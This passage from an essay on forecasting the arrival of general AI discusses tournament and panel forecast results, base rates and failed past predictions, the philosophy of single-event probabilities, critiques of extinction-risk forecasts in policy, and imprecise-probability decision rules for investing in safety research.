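By 2100 the groups nearly agree. If we assume that AI can cause extinction only after AGI arrives, the AI experts' figures imply a risk of about 3.4% given its arrival and the superforecasters' figures a risk of about 0.5%. Timing therefore explains very little of the gap. Most of it concerns what AGI would do, on which no resolved question gives much evidence. (The samples are tiny, and the people who answered one question were not always those who answered the other.)

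### Scoring the near-term questions

Some of the tournament's questions have resolved. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best secondary-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and AI experts had given it 8.6%.

Both numbers were too low, but one event can't show that either group was unreasonable. About one in 43 of the outcomes that good forecasters put at 2.3% should happen, and the tournament had enough questions for a few such surprises. The experts did better on this question, since their forecast of 8.6% was 3.7 times the other group's 2.3%. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now give the experts' view about 79% of the weight on such questions.

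Errors in one direction on several questions are more telling, and the institute's later panel has produced some. When the 2026 survey opened in April, the best AI system had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours on METR's software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best horizon would be by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. In less than three weeks, published results had overtaken the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly overtaken the other two. (On Naam's higher reading of METR's chart, it had passed all three.)

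The panel's longer-range forecast is also slower than the trend. The median expert expected systems to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so this forecast implies that horizons double every 18 to 23 months, depending on whether 2030 means the start or the end of the year. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a doubling every 8 to 13 months. METR had measured a doubling every four to seven months, so both groups expected growth to slow soon. They could still be right, but only if it slows sharply.

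The panel forecast a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, and the result was 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Did base rates mislead the forecasters?

Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, and in a 2022 tournament they gave AI progress lower odds than specialists did. Their odds proved too low, but the tournament can't establish that base rates caused the error, because it compared groups of people and not methods. The specialists also knew more about AI, and may have been right for that reason, whatever method they used.

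Forecasters also had more than one base rate to choose from. In 2022, one forecaster could note that no AI system had ever won Olympiad gold, treat each year as a trial and arrive at a low probability. Another could see that AI systems had often gone from poor to excellent scores on earlier benchmarks within a few years, and arrive at a much higher probability. Benchmarks, unlike general AI, have a record of successes. If superforecasters went wrong by using base rates, they probably used the count of Olympiad medals even though the record of benchmarks was available.

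Superforecasters and experts have since moved closer together. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050. In 2026 they gave it an 80% chance before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does arrive by then. That implies a little over 40% by 2050, though under a different definition of AGI. In both 2025 and 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters' ratings rose by an average of 0.39 points and experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters now expect general AI slightly earlier than experts do, so forecasters who usually start from base rates can still move to earlier dates.

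Forecasters who expected human-level AI early also did well on some measures. Those who registered forecasts for 2025 with the AI Futures Project had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, and they were about right on benchmarks. They underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

### From milestones to general AI

That mixed result is a reason not to read too much into accurate forecasts of milestones. The same people, forecasting the same year, were right about one aspect of AI, too low about a second and too high about a third. Someone who knows how benchmark scores tend to change may know little about customers or voters, let alone general AI.

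Suppose we nonetheless treat the Olympiad result as a test of each group's whole outlook. A person who trusted the superforecasters and the AI experts equally in 2022 would have put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 33%, halfway between their forecasts. Shifting the weights to 79% for the AI experts and 21% for the superforecasters raises it to 41%. This modest increase assumes that an advantage in forecasting mathematics carries over fully to forecasting AGI. Someone who thinks it carries over only slightly should stay near 33%.

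Milestones are more informative when a forecaster has said that their view of general AI depends on them. Suppose a sceptic said in 2022 that AI could not win Olympiad gold without some new kind of reasoning, and that general AI was distant for the same reason. When AI systems won gold in July 2025, that sceptic should have changed both opinions unless the systems had such reasoning. A sceptic who had always expected AI to master mathematics early, because computers can check the answers, had no reason to change their mind. Asking forecasters which results would change their minds is therefore more useful than totalling their scores.

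### Do failed predictions count against new ones?

Critics of short timelines often group new predictions of AGI with Simon's. They argue that people have said AGI was approaching for 60 years and been wrong every time, so we should expect the latest prediction to be wrong too. The reference class is real and the failures are undisputed, but it is hard to decide how to count them.

A forecaster who has already counted the 70 years without general AI and then lowers the estimate again because past predictions failed has used the same fact twice. If somebody had predicted general AI within 20 years in every year from 1956 to 2006, all 51 predictions would be false because nobody had built it by the end of 2026. Laplace's rule would give the next prediction a 1/53 chance of success if each failure counted as a separate trial, but the predictions cover overlapping periods. If a hundred people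 had made the same prediction each year, there would be 5,100 failures but no additional evidence.

Defenders of new predictions correctly reply that early failures come before every eventual success. If general AI arrives in 2030, predictions that it would arrive within 20 years were wrong until 2009 and right from 2010 onwards, though the record would have looked hopeless in 2009. But this doesn't support the new predictions either, because the 51 failures were equally certain whether general AI arrives in 2030, in 2130 or never. They rule out the dates that have passed and leave the relative probabilities of the remaining dates as they were in the prior.

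The failed predictions affect how much weight a new one deserves. By Bayes' rule, a prediction that AGI is near raises the probability only if experts are more likely to make it when AGI is near than when it isn't. Suppose experts would always predict AGI within ten years if it were that close, but would also do so half the time if it weren't. Their prediction would then double the odds, raising Davidson's 2.6% to about 5%. If experts would make the prediction equally often in either case, as Armstrong and Sotala's pattern might suggest, the probability would stay at 2.6%. A record of false predictions can make a new one worthless as evidence, but it doesn't lower the probability below that starting estimate.

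A false alarm would count against the arrival of general AI only if people were less likely to predict it when it is near than when it is far away, which is hard to believe. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander allows for something like the critics' argument. His reasons for keeping 25% of his probability beyond 2045 include a "Nothing Ever Happens" heuristic, which he admits to overapplying. Anyone who predicted at the start of each year that general AI would not arrive that year has been right 70 times out of 70, but they would also have a perfect record just before it arrived, whenever that happened.

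Simon based his predictions on a handful of programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and he had no measure of how far they were from human ability. Forecasters now can extrapolate from time horizons, revenue and automated research, and they have moved their dates as those measures changed. This evidence could still prove inadequate, because researchers in the 1960s also thought their programs had mastered the hard part of intelligence.

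## Does a probability for a one-off event mean anything, and should decisions rest on it?

Laplace's rule gives general AI a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. Nobody can rerun the decade to see how often it does, but the 12% still has a clear meaning as a degree of belief. Whether governments should act on it is a separate question. The best-known argument that they should not is about human extinction, and it is much weaker when applied to the arrival of general AI.

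### What could "12%" mean?

The mathematician Richard von Mises would have said that a probability for a one-off event means nothing. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he says that the theory of probability only describes "mass phenomena and repetitive events", such as games of chance. He called a suitable series of events a collective, and defined an outcome's probability as the limit that its share of cases approaches as the series goes on forever. On this view, an insurer can give a death rate for 41-year-old men in a country, but not a probability that a particular one of them will die. Yap (2022) quotes von Mises as calling it "utter nonsense" to say that a particular man of forty has a 0.011 probability of dying within a year.

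Von Mises's view excludes more than he admitted. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Hájek points out that collectives are infinite, so a probability of death would be meaningless even for a group of a million people. Crovelli, in *On the Possibility of Assigning Probabilities to Singular Cases*, objects that bookmakers quote odds on boxers who have never fought each other, and would go bankrupt if those odds were poor. But bookmakers also build in a profit margin, and they make their money over thousands of fights, which von Mises could treat as a series. There is no comparable series for the arrival of general AI.

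The philosopher Karl Popper proposed the propensity interpretation to make sense of claims about single events in physics, such as that a radium atom has an even chance of decaying within 1,600 years. The interpretation treats a probability as a tendency of a physical set-up. At first he meant repeatable set-ups, but by 1990 he was describing propensities as properties of a whole physical situation, which might occur only once. On that later view, the world at the end of 2026 has some propensity to produce general AI within ten years, and forecasters are trying to estimate it. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that nobody can test a claim about the propensity of a single case.

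Propensities also run from causes to effects. A sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but a positive test has no propensity to have come from a sick patient. Bayes' rule is often used to reason in the other direction, from effects to causes. The forecaster who gave general AI a 28% chance of being "easy" after ten years of failure was reasoning this way, so the 28% cannot be a propensity, even if the chance of a future arrival can be.

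Bruno de Finetti and the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey both tied degrees of belief to betting. On de Finetti's definition, your probability for an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. If your price is 12p for a ticket on general AI arriving by the end of 2036, your probability that it will arrive by then is 12%.

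A person's prices also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose you price tickets on arrival in 2027–2031 and in 2032–2036 at 10p each, and a ticket on the whole decade at 15p. A bookmaker can sell you the two five-year tickets for 20p and buy the ten-year ticket from you for 15p. Whenever general AI arrives, the payouts cancel and you lose 5p. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and you can be sure of avoiding one only if your prices obey the rules of probability.

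Betting is a poor measure of belief when the event would change what the prize is worth. Hájek mentions a man in Britain who placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world had ended during the solar eclipse of August 1999. General AI might make people so rich that an extra pound mattered less to them. Suppose you give it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and expect a pound to be worth half as much to you if it has. Your fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it arrives, with the stake and any winnings both paid on that date, is about 11p rather than 20p. Ramsey avoided this problem by measuring prizes by how much a person wants them. If you are indifferent between a guaranteed outcome worth 20 on that scale and a gamble worth 100 if general AI arrives and 0 if it doesn't, your degree of belief is 20%, regardless of how much a pound would then be worth to you.

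Someone's beliefs could be consistent even if they gave the sun a 99% chance of exploding tomorrow, as Devanesan points out, so Ramsey also asked whether the habit that produces a belief is a good one. If someone judges toadstools to be unwholesome because they are yellow, their confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. For general AI, the relevant habit is the forecaster's way of predicting new technology, and judging it requires a record of earlier predictions.

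Others doubted that every uncertainty has a number. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. In the same year Keynes denied that anyone could give a numerical value to the probability of every argument (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). His later examples were a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the date when a new invention would become obsolete. On Keynes's view, you could reasonably think general AI more likely to arrive by 2050 than by 2036 without having a number for either.

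### The argument against using such numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor do not share von Mises's objection. They write in AI as Normal Technology that they see nothing wrong in principle with probabilities for unique events, and that they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of them. They argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to justify public policy. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, limits people's freedom and imposes burdens on them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the government must be able to explain why, and that a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10% does not help it do this.

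Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. One is to count similar past cases, but they think extinction from AI has no usable reference class. Another is to deduce the probability from a theory. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect on a particular night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and only its location is unknown. Nobody understands AI research that well. Some forecasters start from the amount of computation in a human brain, but they consider this far less reliable than the physics of asteroid impacts, and it doesn't show whether people would lose control of the resulting system.

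Forecasters can also ask people to trust their judgment because of their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts, and found the same sort of speculation that other people offer about superintelligent AI. They also doubt that forecasting skill carries over from other subjects. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not become more worried about aliens.

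Extinction forecasts take decades to resolve, and nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of extinction. Reciprocal scoring avoids the delay by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It has worked as well as ordinary scoring on some questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that when evidence is scarce, forecasters will stay close to the medians published after the last tournament.

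### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can hide a tendency to exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict two different sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but reports 1% when the true probability is lower than that.

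F is a better forecaster than G, but their scores would barely differ. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. If G's minimum forecast is ε, only a fraction ε of the events have a true probability below it. For those events, F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is of the order of ε, so across all events it is of the order of ε², or about 0.0001.

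Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that. Averaging over N events reduces the effect of luck only by a factor of √N, so N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴ before F's advantage becomes clear. With a minimum of 1%, that is a hundred million events. Under the Brier score, F's overall advantage is on the order of ε³, and the number of events needed is on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

The numbers are this large only if F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck affects both scores almost equally, and roughly 100,000 events give F a 95% chance of scoring better. The two forecasts are identical for 99% of those events. Someone who examined only the events to which G gave 1% would need about a thousand, because around five would happen instead of the ten that G's forecasts imply.

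Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%, by the rule of three. A few hundred comparable forecasts can therefore reveal that small risks are exaggerated. Nobody can collect that many for human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds, but mainly because there is no reference class, not because of how forecasts are scored.

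They also point out that the logarithmic score penalizes errors unequally. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives a rare event much too high a probability receives almost none. A forecaster who cannot decide between 1% and one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%. This is the right number for calculating an expected loss, but readers who see only the 0.5% won't know that the forecaster took one in a million just as seriously.

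### Replies from forecasters

A product manager at Metaculus replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in words that others misunderstand. When Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they associated with common phrases about likelihood, their answers varied widely. A number is more exact than a phrase, but people can still disagree about whether it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk of AI doom at only 15%. They would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

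Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. The same reply gives the example of a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of an attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The author seems not to have noticed, but the mistake supports the argument for numbers, since nobody would have found it if the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely" and "a bit more likely".

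Changes in a forecast can also be informative. Metaculus forecasters' probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% on 15 December 2021 to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Articles published in the weeks before Russia invaded on 24 February contradicted one another. This is good evidence that forecasting wars is useful, but Narayanan and Kapoor had not disputed that. A rising estimate of extinction risk might reflect new evidence, or only that forecasters have become more worried.

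One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. The essay claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and this claim has no reference class either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks building dangerous AI imposes a risk on people without their consent could put the burden on developers instead.

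### How far the argument applies to arrival

By most estimates, the arrival of general AI is not a tail event. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 is 2.6% under Davidson's central prior and at least 65% according to the most confident of the AI Futures forecasters. Errors in probabilities of this size show up quickly in a track record. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to ten independent events that each have a 12% chance. The chance that two or fewer happen is 89%, but it would be only about 5% if even odds were correct.

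If general AI arrives and people survive, they can also check the forecast, provided they agree on what counts as general AI. A Metaculus forecast once put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question required only good performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy. A narrower test makes a question easier to settle, but the forecast may then be about something that matters much less than general AI.

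Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of benchmark results and economic effects, and accept that success in forecasting some milestones is evidence that a forecaster will do well on others. The arrival of general AI is more like these milestones than extinction is, because it depends on the same research and forecasting it does not require predicting what the system will do to people. But a good record on some milestones is limited evidence, because some forecasters who were right about benchmarks were wrong about revenue and public attention.

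Another of the essay's readers pointed out that choosing a policy requires knowing what would happen with and without it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one. "No safety work" is much harder to define for AI, because companies want controllable products anyway. People who forecast AI's arrival can at least state what they assume. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if nobody deliberately slows development much, and a government considering a slowdown could ask for a second forecast in which someone does.

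How strong a government's evidence must be also depends on what it plans to do. Narayanan and Kapoor think lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, do not need a justification that would satisfy every reasonable person. An uncertain arrival forecast might be enough for a retraining programme. Supporters of a ban on large training runs would have to show both that general AI is likely to arrive soon and that it is likely to be dangerous.

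Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about unmeasurable forecasting skill therefore applies only weakly to the arrival of general AI. They could still object that nobody has derived the ten-year probability from a good record or a tested theory. A decision-maker who accepts this objection has a wide range of estimates and no agreed way to choose among them.

### Keeping the whole range

Imprecise probability allows a person to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a person's mind to a committee in which each member holds one probability distribution and applies Bayes' rule separately when new evidence arrives. If the members' probabilities of general AI by the end of 2036 run from 2.6% to 65%, the person might pay up to 2.6p for a ticket that pays £1 if it arrives by then, and sell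 one for no less than 65p. They would refuse to trade at prices in between, whereas a person with a single probability is always willing to take at least one side of a bet.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that makes this attitude look reasonable. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution makes both choices best, because the first implies a belief that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. The choices can make sense for a committee whose members all give red a chance of one third but disagree about blue. People may prefer the bets whose odds they know.

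The committee also represents how much evidence there is, which Keynes called the weight of evidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a second has never been tossed. A single probability of heads could be 50% for both coins. An imprecise probability could stay close to 50% for the first coin and range from 0% to 100% for the second.

Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference appears as soon as more evidence comes in. Under Laplace's rule, if the next toss lands heads, the chance of heads rises from 50% to 50.5% for the familiar coin and to 67% for the new one. This describes the difference in evidence well, but it gives no reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin now.

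Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, gives another argument for using a set of probability distributions rather than one. In his example, someone watches an endless stream of 0s and 1s and tries to decide whether it follows a repeating pattern. Gordon Belot proved that anyone with a single distribution who always remains open to changing their mind must be certain, before seeing any data, that they will eventually settle on the right answer, even though they would fail on a great many streams. Weatherson thinks that a person with a suitable set of distributions can be open-minded without being so sure of success.

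### Halpern's review and a choice about safety research

Halpern, the computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, thought Davidson's figure was as reasonable as any other if he had to give a single one. But he did not find the probability of AGI by 2036 very interesting in itself, because he thought its use in making decisions was what mattered. He thought the report's biggest gap was that it did not discuss those decisions. He also asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on his ranges, and suspected that ten clever people would think of relevant factors the report had missed.

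Averaging several distributions into one, as Davidson did, hides how confident the forecaster is in each. Halpern preferred to keep them separate, give each a weight, and use minimax weighted expected regret, a rule he had developed with Samantha Leung. Regret is the difference between what you get and what you would have got from the best choice. For each option, you calculate the expected regret under every distribution, multiply it by the distribution's weight, and take the largest result. You then choose the option with the smallest of these maximums. As evidence makes one distribution almost certain, the rule approaches ordinary expected utility maximization.

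Davidson replied with a simple example about investing in AI safety research, using these payoffs:

| Choice | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose there are five equally weighted distributions. Four assign probability 1 to AGI being far away, and one assigns probability 1 to it being near. The average probability that AGI is near is one fifth, so investing has an expected payoff of 3/5. Not investing has a payoff of 1, so it is the better choice under expected utility. But investing leads to a regret of at most 1, which occurs if AGI is far away, while not investing leads to a regret of 2 if AGI is near, so investing is the better choice under the regret rule.

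The two rules can also disagree about less extreme forecasts. If p is the chance that AGI is near, the expected regret is 1 − p for investing and 2p for not investing. If "near" means within ten years, and 2.6%, 12% and 65% get equal weight, the average chance is about 27%. Investing has the higher expected payoff only when the chance is above one third, so not investing is again the better choice under expected utility. Across these forecasts, the largest expected regret is 0.97 for investing and 1.3 for not investing, so investing is the better choice under the regret rule.

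The regret rule's caution has a drawback, because the result does not depend on how many distributions are on each side. If 99 distributions put AGI far away and one put it near, all equally weighted, investing would still be the better choice under the rule. But the result changes if we combine distributions that agree. Merging Davidson's four "far" distributions and adding their weights leaves "near" with a quarter of the weight of "far". The largest weighted regret is then 0.5 (a quarter of 2) for not investing and 1 for investing, so not investing becomes the better choice. The forecaster has to decide what counts as a separate distribution, much as users of Laplace's rule have to decide what counts as a trial.

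### Objections to imprecise probability

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that people with imprecise probabilities can turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers you a bet that costs you £10 if general AI arrives by the end of 2036 and pays you £15 if it doesn't. They then offer you the opposite bet, which pays £15 if it arrives and costs £10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of £5. If your probability ranges from 2.6% to 65%, each bet has a positive expected value under some distributions and a negative one under others. You might therefore refuse both, whereas anyone with a single probability would accept at least one.

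Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not made his case. Other philosophers reject the requirement behind Elga's argument, that a rational person must never make a series of choices that turns out worse than another available series. A person who knows from the start that both bets are coming can also plan to take them together, so Elga's objection is strongest when the second offer is a surprise.

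A badly chosen set can also prevent learning, a problem known as belief inertia. Weatherson describes a person watching the endless stream of digits whose set includes a huge variety of distributions. If every digit is 0, each distribution will eventually favour a repeating pattern. But after any number of 0s, some distributions will still favour randomness, because they initially gave a run of that length an even lower probability than random chance would. The person therefore never becomes confident that there is a pattern. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines this problem for people who include every distribution compatible with their evidence.

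*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) argues that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids belief inertia, the failure of a range of probabilities to narrow as evidence accumulates. A limited set of priors for general AI also avoids it. Suppose the set contains every first-trial probability from 1/3,000, the lowest that Davidson considered reasonable, to the 1/2 of Laplace's rule, with one virtual success in each case. In 1956, the chance of general AI within ten years ranged from 0.3% to 91%. After 70 failures, the top of the range has fallen to 12%, while the bottom is still about 0.3%. However, the 1/3,000 is itself a judgment, so the lower end of the range is no more objective than a single estimate would be.

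Learning something can also widen an imprecise range, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose an AI company has secretly tested a new system, and your probability that it passed ranges from 10% to 90%. An employee who knows the result tosses a fair coin out of your sight and tells you only that either the coin landed heads and the system passed, or it landed tails and the system failed. Your probability of heads was exactly 50%, but it must now equal your probability that the system passed, so it ranges from 10% to 90%. It would have widened in the same way if the employee had told you that the coin and the test did not match. It seems strange that you should give up a precise belief about a fair coin whichever answer you hear. Weatherson admits that his version of imprecise probability makes this objection harder to answer.

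Someone who accepts these oddities still needs a decision rule, and the available rules disagree. The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. With a range from 2.6% to 65%, his rule permits either investing in safety research or not, while the regret rule recommends investing. Bradley applied imprecise probability to climate decisions, reached largely negative conclusions, and called decisions under such severe uncertainty "inevitably difficult."

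The choice is easier when preparation is cheap. Suppose that investing in safety research when AGI is far away has a payoff of 0.9 instead of 0. Investing then has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that AGI is near exceeds about 5%. With the forecasts of 2.6%, 12% and 65% weighted equally, investing is now the better choice under both expected utility and the regret rule. Someone who trusts only the 2.6% forecast would still decline, but by their own calculation investing would lower their expected payoff by less than 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who asked whether uncertainty applies in both directions would also require those policies to help if the risk is high.
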